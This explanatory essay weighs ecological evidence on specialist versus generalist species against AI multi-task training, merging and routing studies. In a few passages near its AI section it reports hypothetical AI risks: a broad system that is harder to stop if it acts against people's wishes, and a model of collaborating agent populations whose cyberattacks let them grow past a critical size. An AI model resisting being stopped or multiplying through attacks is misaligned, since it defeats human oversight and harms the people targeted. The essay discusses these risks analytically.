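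Coarse grain makes the geometric mean the right one only if much of the population also faces the same conditions in the same generation, a requirement set out in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*. A drought across the whole range of a species meets this condition. With scattered dry patches, half the members of a lineage might spend their lives in wet places and half in dry places every year, so good and bad results would still average out across the lineage.

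### How much the result depends on the model

Levins knew his graphs left out a great deal, so he tried to reach the same result with different simplifications. In a second model, each species has a fixed total of fitness to distribute over a range of environments. If the environments form a fine-grained patchwork that does not change over time, the best strategy is to put all of it into the most common environment. If they alternate over time, the best strategy is to distribute fitness in proportion to how often each occurs. With wet conditions 90% of the time, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a niche breadth of 1.22. Under this strategy, the species' long-run growth equals the logarithm of its fitness total minus the uncertainty of the environment, so even the best strategy yields slower growth when conditions are less predictable.

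A third model, of a single gene with two versions, also produced broad niches in sufficiently varied, uncertain environments. Levins called a conclusion that holds across different models a robust theorem. His theorem was that uncertain environments lead to broad niches, while varied but certain ones lead to specialisation. By this theorem, variety alone does not favour generalists, although it is often taken as an argument for them.

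The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the first two models assume that an organism can gain in one environment only by losing in another. They therefore cannot show where that trade-off comes from or how common it is. The usual explanation is *antagonistic pleiotropy*, in which a single version of a gene improves fitness in one environment and reduces it in another. For example, an enzyme that works well in the cold may work poorly in the heat. Researchers have often looked for such trade-offs without finding them, which led theorists to ask whether breadth could be a disadvantage even where no trade-off exists.

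### Costs without a direct trade-off

One such disadvantage comes from weaker selection. Suppose a new mutation helps only in wet conditions, where it gives an advantage of *s*. In *The Evolutionary and Molecular Features of Broad Host-Range Necrotrophy*, Newman and Derbyshire (2020) give its chance of spreading through a generalist population as 2*ps*, where *p* is the probability of meeting the environment in which it helps. For a specialist, *p* is 1. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of spreading through a population of wet specialists, but only 0.5% in a generalist population that meets wet conditions a quarter of the time. This happens even if the generalist has every gene the specialist has and its adaptations to dry conditions don't interfere, because it has less opportunity to benefit from each improvement.

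The same weakness lets harmful mutations build up, a process called *mutation accumulation*. Copying errors constantly produce new mutations, and selection removes them only when they do harm. *Mutational collapse of fitness in marginal habitats* (Kawecki, Barton and Fry, 1997) models mutations that are harmful in a little-used habitat and nearly neutral in the main one. If the little-used habitat contributes less than a threshold share of the population's reproduction, selection is too weak to remove them. Fitness there falls, the habitat contributes even fewer offspring, and selection weakens further. The species ends up specialised in its main habitat without gaining anything in return. Antagonistic pleiotropy makes this collapse easier, but the model does not require it.

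Slower adaptation matters most when the environment keeps changing, as it does for a parasite whose hosts are evolving defences. A generalist parasite has to keep up with several hosts at once, and selection for keeping up with each is weaker. Biologists call the resulting shortfall *lag load*, the gap between a population's average fitness and that of the best possible type in its current environment. Bono and colleagues suggest that generalists may also lag because they have fewer ways to improve. A specialist can benefit from a mutation that would be disastrous in other environments, while a generalist needs mutations that work across its whole range, or later mutations that repair the damage from earlier ones. The researchers presented this as a hypothesis that nobody had yet tested directly.

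Earlier models without trade-offs produced specialists only in fairly special circumstances, such as when one habitat was very rare or when hosts and parasites were constantly evolving in response to each other. Draghi (2021), in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs*, showed that a single period of adaptation could produce them. The main simulations followed populations of 10,000 organisms that encountered a rare environment 25% of the time and a common one 75%. Separate genes controlled performance in each environment, so improving it in one did not directly reduce it in the other. The organisms began equally well adapted to both, at about half their maximum fitness. They could also evolve a tendency to reject the rare environment and keep searching, with a 25% chance of dying each time they did so.

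With that risk of death, rejecting the rare environment is advantageous only when fitness in the common one is at least 1.44 times as high as in the rare one. Many populations crossed this threshold because selection improved performance faster in the environment they met more often. When sexual reproduction shuffled genes freely, 204 of 400 populations became specialists, compared with all 400 when there was no shuffling. Without shuffling, useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete instead of combining, and those that help in the common environment tend to win.

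The outcome was also very stable. In a larger set of simulations, Draghi could class more than 99% of the populations as specialist or generalist by generation 200,000, and none of these had switched by generation 400,000. Yet a generalist fully adapted to both environments would have beaten any specialist. The specialists met the rare environment so seldom that selection hardly improved their performance in it. This weakens the inference that began the theory, that if specialists exist, a generalist could never match them. The specialists' ancestors may only have improved faster in one environment and then stopped visiting the other.

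### Can a larger population make up the difference?

A species that uses more resources can often support a larger population, which produces more mutations. Visher and Boots report Michael Whitlock's 1996 finding that the specialist's advantage in acquiring useful mutations disappears if the generalist's population grows in proportion to its niche breadth. For example, suppose there are 10,000 specialists and 20,000 generalists that use two environments equally. A mutation that helps in one environment has half the chance of spreading among the generalists, but twice as many such mutations arise, so the two effects cancel out.

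Proportional growth is plausible if the generalist lives as densely on each resource as the specialist does and over an equally large area. It is less plausible if specialists already occupy those resources and the generalist gets only what is left.

Even when the condition holds, the generalist adapts more slowly. A standard approximation is that a useful mutation takes 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of size N, where s is the mutation's effective advantage. If the advantage is 1% in the relevant environment, the mutation takes about 1,800 generations to spread through the 10,000 specialists and about 4,000 through the 20,000 generalists. This delay may hardly matter in a stable environment, because both populations eventually acquire the improvement. But the improvement may be out of date by the time it has spread if the host is evolving rapidly.

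### How both kinds can persist

The drawbacks of generality explain why generalists do not always win, but not why specialists and generalists often live side by side. Visher and Boots note that a host with no specialist parasite can favour generalists, though probably only until a specialist evolves to fill the gap. Coevolution is another possible explanation. In one model that Visher and Boots review, some hosts evolve resistance to a wide range of parasites but reproduce more slowly, while others lose resistance and reproduce faster. Broad parasites then infect the resistant hosts and narrow ones infect the others, so the whole range of breadths can persist.

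Crowding can also work against specialists, because those that become common use up their own resource. In Draghi's model, adding a penalty for overcrowding made specialisation less likely, but it mostly changed which strategy took over rather than producing a lasting mixture. Intermediate preferences persisted in only two of the 48 combinations of settings, and only in a few runs of each.

### What favours each strategy

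Movement between places can turn variety in space into uncertainty for the next generation. A patchy landscape is effectively constant for a family whose offspring stay where their parents lived, but offspring scattered at random by the wind may land anywhere. Brown and Pavlovic (1992), in *Evolution in heterogeneous environments*, found that as patches became coarser, the stable outcome changed from one generalist species to several specialists, and that the migration rate at which this happened depended on the organisms' ecology. Sexton and colleagues describe another model in which a moderate rate of movement between sites was enough for a generalist to outcompete local specialists that were fitter at their own sites. Movement favors specialization instead when organisms can choose their habitat, because they can return to the conditions that suit them, and selection then adapts them further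 to those conditions.

| | Favours specialists | Favours generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Intermediate types do badly in both environments | Intermediate types do nearly as well as specialists |
| Frequency | One environment is much more common | Several environments are about equally common |
| Change over time | Conditions are stable or predictable | Conditions change unpredictably for most of the population at once |
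| Movement | Offspring stay put or choose their habitat | Offspring scatter widely and at random |
| Pace of adaptation | Hosts, prey or competitors keep evolving | Slow adaptation does little harm |
| Population size | Breadth brings few extra individuals | Population grows at least in proportion to breadth |

The models disagree most about variation within a single lifetime. Such variation favours generalists in Lynch and Gabriel's 1987 model. In Gilchrist's 1995 model, large variation within a lifetime favours specialists, and generalists are favoured when conditions differ greatly between generations but little within them. Part of the disagreement may come from whether bad conditions slow the organism or kill it. Sexton and colleagues explain that Gilchrist distinguished the range of conditions in which an organism grows and reproduces well from the range in which it survives. A lizard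 that moves slowly on a cold morning can catch up in the afternoon, so it may do best by specialising in warm hours. But a single frost could kill it, so it may still need a broad tolerance of cold.

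## Do real generalists pay a price, and does the comparison with AI hold?

Theory gives several reasons why a generalist might do worse than a specialist, and the simplest way to test this is to give both the same food and see which grows faster. Opulente, LaBella and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts*, using a group of single-celled fungi that includes baker's yeast and more than a thousand other species. They assembled 1,154 genomes and measured how fast 853 strains grew on 18 carbon sources, such as glucose and lactose, and 6 nitrogen sources.

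They classed a strain as a generalist if it could live on significantly more carbon sources than chance would predict, and as a specialist if significantly fewer. This gave 95 generalists and 110 specialists, with the other 648 strains in between. For each carbon source, they called the top quarter of growth rates fast and the bottom quarter slow.

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon sources used (median) | 4 | 12 |
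| Fast growth rates, all foods | 15% | 33% |
| Slow growth rates, all foods | 38% | 20% |
| Fast growth rates, each strain's best food only | 9% | 43% |

The generalists' lead was even larger in the last row, where a disadvantage of breadth ought to appear because a specialist might excel only on its favourite food. No specialist was the fastest grower on any carbon source. "That really, really surprised us," says Chris Todd Hittinger, one of the study's leaders, in the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *These Jacks-of-all-trades are masters, too*. Each additional carbon source went with about 36 more genes, and the genomes suggest that specialists evolved repeatedly by losing genes and abilities. This fits the models in which a species loses breadth without gaining anything in return.

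Generalist yeasts may still have disadvantages that the study did not detect. It compares species that differ in many ways, so a generally vigorous yeast could grow fast and eat many foods even if each extra food slowed it down a little. Growth in a laboratory dish is also only one kind of success. Yeasts of the genus *Hanseniaspora*, which includes many specialists, outgrow baker's yeast on grapes at harvest. Opulente and colleagues report "limited evidence for trade-offs" and think some probably exist in natural habitats. Hittinger says the team has not yet explained why all yeasts aren't generalists.

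### Microbes in their own habitats

Surveying microbes in their natural habitats avoids the problem of artificial conditions. Von Meijenfeldt, Hogeweg and Dutilh (2023), in *A social niche breadth score reveals niche range strategies*, analysed 22,518 samples from 140 types of habitat, including soils, oceans and animal guts. They gave each genus a niche breadth score, which is higher the more the microbial communities it occurs in differ from one another.

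In most habitats, the genera with high scores were also more abundant locally. Specialists were scarcer, but their numbers varied less from sample to sample. The generalists also had shorter predicted doubling times, which suggests that many are opportunists that multiply quickly when conditions suit them. However, generalists were not more abundant on corals and seagrasses, and *Prochlorococcus*, an open-ocean specialist, is among the most abundant genera in the data.

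The study scored genera rather than species, and a genus can score high as a generalist because each of its species specialises in a different community. Von Meijenfeldt and colleagues found that the species in generalist genera differed more in their genes than those in specialist genera. Some of the success they attribute to generalists may therefore belong to groups of related specialists, which would be a much better precedent for a collection of narrow AI systems than for a single broad one.

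### Watching breadth evolve

Experiments can start every population from the same ancestor, which removes many of the differences that complicate surveys. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* on glucose for tens of thousands of generations. Cooper (2014) recalls in *The Origins of Specialization* that the populations at first gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. By 20,000 generations, however, a respiration test showed that they had become worse at using many other foods. The same losses appeared in separate populations, so Cooper and Lenski concluded that mutations that helped on glucose did harm elsewhere.

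Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, reversed much of that conclusion by measuring growth instead of respiration. The respiration test had indicated that the bacteria had become worse at using glucose, although their competitive fitness on it had risen by about 70%. Across all combinations of population and food, Leiby and Marx counted 165 gains and 99 losses in growth at 20,000 generations, but 119 gains and 167 losses at 50,000.

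Most of the later losses occurred in populations with faulty DNA repair, which mutate about a hundred times as fast as normal. At 50,000 generations, the populations with normal repair still had more gains (80) than losses (52), which leaves 39 gains and 115 losses for the fast mutators. Unused abilities had mostly decayed because mutations accumulated, not because losing them improved growth on glucose. The experiment included no generalist populations, so it cannot show whether a generalist would have grown less well on glucose.

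Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*. They evolved 448 lineages of baker's yeast for about 500 generations. Some lineages grew with a constant level of salt or copper, or with neither, while others alternated daily between two levels. The researchers plotted each lineage's gain in fitness without the chemical against its gain at a high dose. A straight line between the averages for the two kinds of specialist showed how a generalist would perform if its breadth did not reduce its fitness gains.

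Slightly more than half of the lineages from changing environments fell below this line, 58 of 105 with salt and 46 of 88 with copper. (The paper gives the copper share as 82%, but its own counts make it 52%.) Most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from the line, while 17 salt lineages and 8 copper lineages were above it. Breadth usually came with worse performance or no detectable difference, but occasionally with better performance. Yeast adapted to copper did not lose fitness without it, so the two conditions did not directly conflict. The copper generalists below the line had most likely adapted more slowly and not yet caught up.

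A third experiment also tested how generalists cope with something new. Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, kept wheat curl mites, a crop pest, on wheat, on barley, or alternating between the two every three generations. The growth rates after 60 generations imply that the alternating mites produced about 42% fewer mites on wheat in two weeks than the wheat specialists, and about 24% fewer on barley than the barley specialists. On rye, which none of them had encountered during the experiment, the alternating mites produced about 40% more than the wheat specialists and 88% more than the barley specialists.

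### Cost-free breadth may be temporary

The mites showed no disadvantage on barley at generation 45 but did at generation 60. The two tests used different cages and numbers of mites, so the timing is uncertain, but other experiments show a similar delay. Visher and Boots describe work by Satterwhite and T. F. Cooper in which *E. coli* adapting to several resources kept pace with specialists at first but later fell behind. They also cite a meta-analysis by Bono and others that found trade-offs more often in longer experiments and in constant environments.

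One explanation is that a mutation can help a poorly adapted organism in every environment, but as the organism nears the limit of what is possible, improving in one environment makes it worse in another. Biologists call this limit a Pareto front, the set of types that cannot get better in one environment without getting worse in another. *Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization* reports an evolution experiment with two sugars that fits this explanation. Some populations first improved on galactose without getting worse on fructose, but all further improvement on galactose came with a loss on fructose. No generalist evolved in the treatment that supplied both sugars.

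The yeast survey is harder to fit into this account, because it found no trade-off even though its species have had more than 400 million years to reach their limits. They may be close to those limits in soil or on fruit and still far from them in a laboratory. Visher and Boots add that rich laboratory food can hide trade-offs that would matter when food is scarce, and that researchers may have to measure many traits to find the one that suffers. A study that finds no trade-off may therefore have measured the wrong trait, used the wrong conditions or stopped too early. But an explanation that covers every negative result is hard to refute, and some generalists may face no trade-off.

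### Do specialists die out more often?

Specialists fare worse over the long term than their steady numbers in the microbial survey might suggest. According to Visher and Boots, broad evolutionary trends indicate that specialist lineages go extinct at higher rates than generalist ones, even though they tend to specialise on more stable environments. Skoracka and colleagues cite research in which specialists were also more vulnerable to habitat loss, disturbance and fragmentation. Their mites illustrate why, since harvesting removes the wheat for months and a population that can live on other grasses can move to them.

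These are correlations, and breadth may not be the whole cause. Specialists often have small ranges and small populations, which raise the risk of extinction on their own. Specialists can also remain common as a group despite a high extinction rate, because new ones can keep evolving from generalists, as they did among the yeasts.

### Where species and AI systems differ

To apply this to AI, we have to treat tasks as environments and performance as fitness. Treating tasks as environments is fairly natural, but performance is a looser match for fitness because fitness, unlike a test score, depends on descendants. A model that does badly at chemistry one day is just as capable the next, so its losses don't multiply the way an organism's do across generations. Bet-hedging is more relevant to the company that sells the model, because losing customers leaves it less money to spend on the next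 version.

Multiplication also matters when every step of a job must succeed. Suppose the hypothetical specialist's fitness values of 1.0 and 0.2, and the generalist's 0.5 in both environments, are their chances of completing two kinds of step. If a job has one step of each kind and the steps are independent, the specialist completes it 20% of the time and the generalist 25%. But software can send each step to the system that does it best, and two specialists with opposite strengths would always complete the job if the handover worked. In nature, organisms that can choose their habitat tend to specialise, and software can easily make the equivalent choice for AI systems. Specialists may therefore be more practical in AI than the natural evidence suggests.

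AI also differs from animals in how easily its capacity can grow. An animal has a limited supply of energy, whereas a developer who wants to add a language without weakening a model's mathematics can pay for a larger network and more training. Generality may then raise the developer's costs instead of lowering the model's test scores. The yeasts are a loose parallel, since the generalists had more genes and did not grow more slowly. Capacity is still firmly limited wherever memory, speed or electricity is scarce, as in a phone or a car.

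Developers can also copy a model exactly, which organisms cannot do when they reproduce. A developer can then turn one copy into a specialist and keep the original general. A stored model does not lose unused skills as the fast-mutating bacteria did, although retraining may damage those skills. Withdrawing a model is also less final than extinction, because a company can bring it back if it has kept the weights.

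Finally, an AI system's designers choose its niche. In Draghi's simulations, populations became specialists partly because they seldom met the rarer environment. A developer can correct that imbalance by adding training examples of the rare task, if enough exist. The success of generalists in soil is therefore weak evidence about what engineers could build. The closest equivalent to natural selection in AI is the influence that customers and competitors still have on which systems stay in use.

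### Selection does not favour safety

Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, whether or not it harms people. Opulente and colleagues identified 11 of their yeasts as opportunistic human pathogens, whose diets ranged from 2 carbon sources to 15. The mix of specialists and generalists among these was similar to the mix among their harmless relatives, so breadth of diet did not predict which yeasts were pathogens. Eleven species is a small sample, and breadth of diet is very different from the breadth that worries AI researchers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that generalists are more harmful than specialists.

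Competition between AI systems might not favour safety either. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two countries run by AI in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to meeting its citizens' every wish, and the other puts less effort into them. The article warns that competition need not favour the more generous country. This is a thought experiment, but it shows a gap in the analogy. Ecology can help predict which AI systems will perform well and last, but it bears only indirectly on which will be safe.

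The indirect effect can go either way. Skoracka and colleagues note that generalists dominate among agricultural pests, and the ability to live on several plants can help a pest survive crop rotation. An AI system that copes well with unfamiliar situations should have fewer accidents in them than a fragile specialist, but it might be harder to stop if it acted against people's wishes.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing the risk from AI applications with indicators taken from theoretical ecology. To illustrate the method, it derives three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems, rather than models of niche breadth. It also discusses the method's limitations and its use in governance, but it does not establish whether specialists are safer.

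*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models a population of agents that grows when successful attempts bring in resources and shrinks when defences remove members. If the agents collaborate, a larger population is more likely to succeed at cyberattacks. Above a critical size, the population gains members faster than it loses them. The paper recommends deploying larger populations gradually while testing how their abilities grow. It calls its theory a toy that cannot give precise predictions. But if the mechanism is real, a safety test of one agent, however narrow, could miss a danger that depends on how many are running.

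### What carries over

The prediction about changing conditions holds up best despite these differences, because it does not depend on genes or reproduction. A system trained under varied conditions should cope better with unfamiliar ones, as the alternating mites did on rye, but may do somewhat worse than a specialist on the work the specialist was trained for. Stable work favours specialists, and predictable change can too, since an owner can switch between them on schedule. Unpredictable change is harder for a collection of specialists to handle, because the right one may not exist yet.

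Specialist AI systems are likely to be fragile too, although for slightly different reasons. A system that depends on one kind of input or one group of customers has little to fall back on when that changes. If one specialist in a collection fails, every job that needs it can stop. Saved weights allow a quick recovery from a deleted file or a bankrupt supplier, but they don't help when the work has changed.

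The shape of the trade-off also matters, but we can't infer it for neural networks from biology. If a broad system does nearly as well as a specialist on each task, giving up generalists would gain little performance. If it does much worse, the specialists' better performance could justify the expense of building them. The experiments do suggest how to measure the difference. Researchers should compare systems of equal size and training budget, include the specialist's best task, and repeat the comparison as the systems improve, because a generalist's disadvantage may appear only later. They can do this much more directly with neural networks than with yeasts, by training one network on many tasks and a separate network on each.

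## Does learning many tasks help or hurt each one?

A network that learns many tasks uses the same weights for all of them, so adjusting the weights to improve one task can also change performance on the others. Researchers call it *positive transfer* when training on one task improves performance on another, and *negative interference* or *negative transfer* when it makes performance worse. Both often occur in the same model.

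### What one training step does to another task

Training reduces a model's error, which researchers call the loss. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the task's gradient. The algorithm then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and the loss falls.

Suppose the algorithm takes a step of size η to improve task B. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two tasks, the effect on task A is approximately

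change in loss on A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the step on B also improves A. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step makes A worse.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for task A and (−0.5, 1) for task B. The dot product is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, a step on B lowers B's loss by 0.125 and raises A's by 0.05.

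Training on both tasks at once reduces the conflict. The two gradients sum to (0.5, 1), and a step against this sum lowers A's loss by 0.05 and B's by 0.075. In two separate networks, the losses would fall faster, by 0.1 and 0.125. But if B has three times as many examples as A, the sum becomes (−0.5, 3), and A's loss rises by 0.05. So interference depends on the mix of data as well as the tasks.

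The formula describes one small training step. The gradients change over thousands of steps, so training on one task can help another early on, when almost any improvement helps both, and hurt it later. Similarly, in some evolution experiments, trade-offs appeared only after many generations.

### Running out of room

Tasks can also compete when their gradients do not conflict, because a network can represent only so many features, the patterns it uses to work out answers. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a simplified network whose tasks have no features in common. They proved that the best such network ranks every feature by its utility and keeps as many as it has room for:

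utility of a feature = frequency of its task × reduction in that task's loss

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%. In each task, the best feature reduces the loss by 1, the next by 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, as in the researchers' main simulations. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all higher than the rare task's best feature, at 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. A separate network of the same size, trained only on the rare task, would learn its four best features. This is probably the clearest performance argument for specialists.

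The simulations also showed how a narrow network loses what it has learned. The researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch, but training on the common tasks erased it before the next batch, while wide networks kept enough to build on.

### What changes as models grow

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters (weights). They added two invented puzzles to ordinary training text. One required the model to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the other used addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The puzzles appeared anywhere from about 1,000 times per batch to once every ten batches, and only the larger models learned them when they were rare.

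To measure interference, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve performance on the ordering puzzle. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. The researchers attribute this to random collisions, in which ordinary text keeps disturbing the weights used for the puzzle. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average was below 0.0001. The measurement covered a selected group of neurons and a puzzle that had little to do with the surrounding text, so the result applies more to unrelated tasks than to directly conflicting ones.

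Another remedy is to show the model more examples of the rare task. Huang and colleagues suggest this might take fewer resources than enlarging the model, though other tasks would then get a smaller share of the training.

Size also mattered in an experiment with video games. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in 26 Atari games, given the player's actions. Kim trained a separate network for each game and one on all 26, using about two hours of play per game. When every network had 24 layers of the same width, the separate ones predicted better in all four games for which Kim shows the comparison.

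However, the separate networks were much larger in total. Kim's figures imply about 75 million parameters for each, so all 26 together would have nearly 2 billion, while the joint network had 75 million for all the games. The comparison is fair for someone who needs to model one game, but it favours the specialists if the aim is to cover all 26.

Joint training had a different benefit. When each game had its own network, making the network larger eventually worsened its predictions in six of the games, because it memorised its two hours of play instead of learning how the game worked. In two others, extra size worsened predictions before improving them. But once the joint network was large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly, making it larger never worsened its predictions for any game. Kim thinks the variety of games discouraged memorisation. Breadth can therefore be useful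 when each task has little data, even if the tasks share few skills. However, Kim concludes that size alone had not yet overcome the interference.

### Help in one direction, harm in the other

The choice of tasks also matters. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned six language models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in 751 runs. They turned a set of neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, such as defining a term, criticising a study's methods, or answering a "multi-hop" question that combines several facts. Every run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types. They then tested the model on a type it had not practised.

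In the largest model, replacing an average exercise type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points. Replacing an average type with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs of types, but had clearly opposite signs in only three.

The one-step formula cannot explain this asymmetry, because g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A. The fixed budget may explain part of it, since adding multi-hop questions leaves fewer examples of everything else, including types that might have taught definitions better. Some of the apparent harm may come from losing those examples.

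Training on one harmful task type could cancel most of the benefit of training on the others. Practice on all seven other types raised the largest model's multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%, but dropping methodological critiques and two other types raised it to 34%. Critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9 to 12 points at every model size, so larger models did not reduce the interference. This does not necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, who studied limited model capacity during pre-training. Siboni and Rostami had a budget of 6,000 examples, which a larger network does not increase, and they trained only a small set of added weights in each model.

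They scored the longer answers by their similarity to reference answers written by another AI model, so some of the effects may reflect style. When they counted only single-sentence answers, the two largest gains from choosing a better mixture remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

How alike two tasks looked did not predict transfer well. On multi-hop questions and critiques in the neuroscience material, choosing the exercise types most similar to the target gave accuracy 3 to 16 points lower than choosing those with a measured benefit. The number of types was also a poor predictor. In the largest model, it explained 11% of the variation in accuracy on a given target, while which types were used explained 77%.

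Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, studied the same question in pre-training. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. A standard version is

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The exponent β determines how quickly the loss falls as D grows. The researchers added a coefficient γ for each kind of text, making the exponent β + γ. If γ is positive, that kind of text reduces the loss on a given test faster than the standard law predicts, and if it is negative, more slowly.

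The coefficients come from a fit to 52 openly available models. On HumanEval, a programming test, computer code (γ = 0.47) and mathematics (γ = 1.34) helped, while books and encyclopedias interfered. In one comparison, removing code from the training text cut the exponent for HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. With the lower exponent, doubling the amount of text would reduce the last term of the formula by 12% instead of 27%. Combining code with mathematics or science helped more than their separate effects would suggest.

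These coefficients are associations among existing models whose data mixes varied in only a few ways, so they do not prove that mathematics teaches programming better than code does. The researchers checked the predictions by training small models, with 30 million and 150 million parameters, on the mixes predicted to be best and worst for three tests. The predicted best mix beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, but in one of them an equal mix of everything beat both.

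Whether training on one task helps or hurts others can also depend on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Siboni and Rostami, by contrast, found broadly similar results across models and concluded that transfer is a property of the data.

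Cheng and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly changes which reasoning strategies a model prefers. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question across 16 attempts, down from 3.24. The training helps on tasks that need a favoured strategy and hurts on tasks that need a neglected one. Two models can start with different preferences, so the same training can affect them differently, and a measurement on one is a useful but imperfect guide to the other.

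### Five skills, together or apart

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares one generalist with several specialists more directly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train five copies of a 4-billion-parameter model as specialists, one each in mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools. They trained a sixth copy on all five skills at once. They also combined the specialists by distillation, training another copy to imitate whichever specialist suited each question. The table gives average scores on the tests for each skill.

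| Skill | Its own specialist | Joint training | Five specialists combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Coding | 61.9 | 59.9 | 61.1 |
| Science | 30.0 | 30.4 | 31.2 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| Using tools | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

Joint training matched or beat the specialists except in coding, and it took 58% as much computing time as training the five specialists and combining them. The separate training runs tended to change the model's weights in mildly similar directions, most of all among mathematics, coding and science. Since each change is the sum of many training steps, this is roughly what one would expect if the gradients mostly agreed.

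Joint training hurt performance on some individual problems, which the averages don't show. The researchers say that it helped on 16 of 30 competition mathematics problems and hurt on 11, with three ties. However, their results table shows that the joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 problems, worse on 9 and the same on 9. The gains were also concentrated in a few problems. On one, the success rate rose from 5% to 55%, and without the four most improved problems, the joint model would have done slightly worse overall than the specialist.

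Joint training may also have damaged the model's ability to judge its own reasoning, which the main tests did not measure. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning and asked whether that reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The joint model scored 58 on average, compared with 83 for the model before reinforcement learning and 81 for the five specialists combined by distillation. This could matter for safety, because some methods of supervising AI rely on models to check reasoning. However, the scores may exaggerate the drop, because any reply without a readable verdict was counted as a judgement that the reasoning was insufficient.

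### Training apart, then combining

Specialists can also be trained separately and then combined into one model. One method is to average their weights, which is possible when the specialists began as copies of the same model, because each weight then has a counterpart in the others. Plain averaging often works badly because it dilutes what each specialist learned. In *To Mix or To Merge*, it gave an average score of 53.7 over nine tests, compared with 61.2 for joint training. Another method reached 61.0 by discarding small weight changes and resolving conflicts between increases and decreases to the same weight before merging. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate the specialists, reached 61.6.

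The business software company ServiceNow has used this approach in a product. In *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025), it reports both interference and beneficial transfer when fine-tuning a model on many tasks. It therefore trained several versions on a shared core of data plus different specialised material, then averaged their weights in chosen proportions. A version with extra mathematics data improved results in advanced mathematics, while the tasks closest to the company's business did best with a balanced mix. Merging still produces a single general model, so it avoids some interference but does not provide the safety benefits of narrow competence.

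Routing keeps the specialists separate and adds a small network, the router, that decides which to use. The usual form is a mixture of experts, in which one large model contains many sub-networks and activates only a few for each token. Developers normally train these experts together, and an expert need not correspond to a recognisable subject, so a mixture of experts is usually still a generalist.

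In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) made three specialists by training copies of a 410-million-parameter model separately on code, science and fiction, then trained a router to weight their predictions. The comparison model trained on all three subjects for the same total number of steps.

| Loss on new text (lower is better) | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist (fiction) | 2.10 | 2.89 | 2.22 | 2.40 |
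| One model trained on everything | 1.96 | 2.64 | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| Three specialists with a router | 1.88 | 2.56 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

The routed system beat the best single specialist by 7.7%, but it beat the model trained on everything by only 0.5%. The first gap is large because a fiction specialist handles science and code badly. The second is the fair test of a collection of specialists against a generalist, and on average the two were almost equal. Training on everything made the model worse than the specialists at code and science but better at fiction. A larger model trained on everything, with 1.4 billion parameters, beat the routed system.

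Routing has practical drawbacks too. Kumaresan's system runs every specialist on every input, so three specialists need about three times the computation of one. The router can also fail. In one of three runs of a test with Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, it sent almost all the Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist, and the system lost nearly all the benefit of having a Yoruba specialist. The main practical advantage is that organisations can contribute specialists without sharing their data.

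*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) argues that a single model trained on mixed data faces an unavoidable interference penalty, equal to a measure of how different the sources are. The paper also argues that a routed system can benefit from these differences, because they make it easier to tell which specialist to use.

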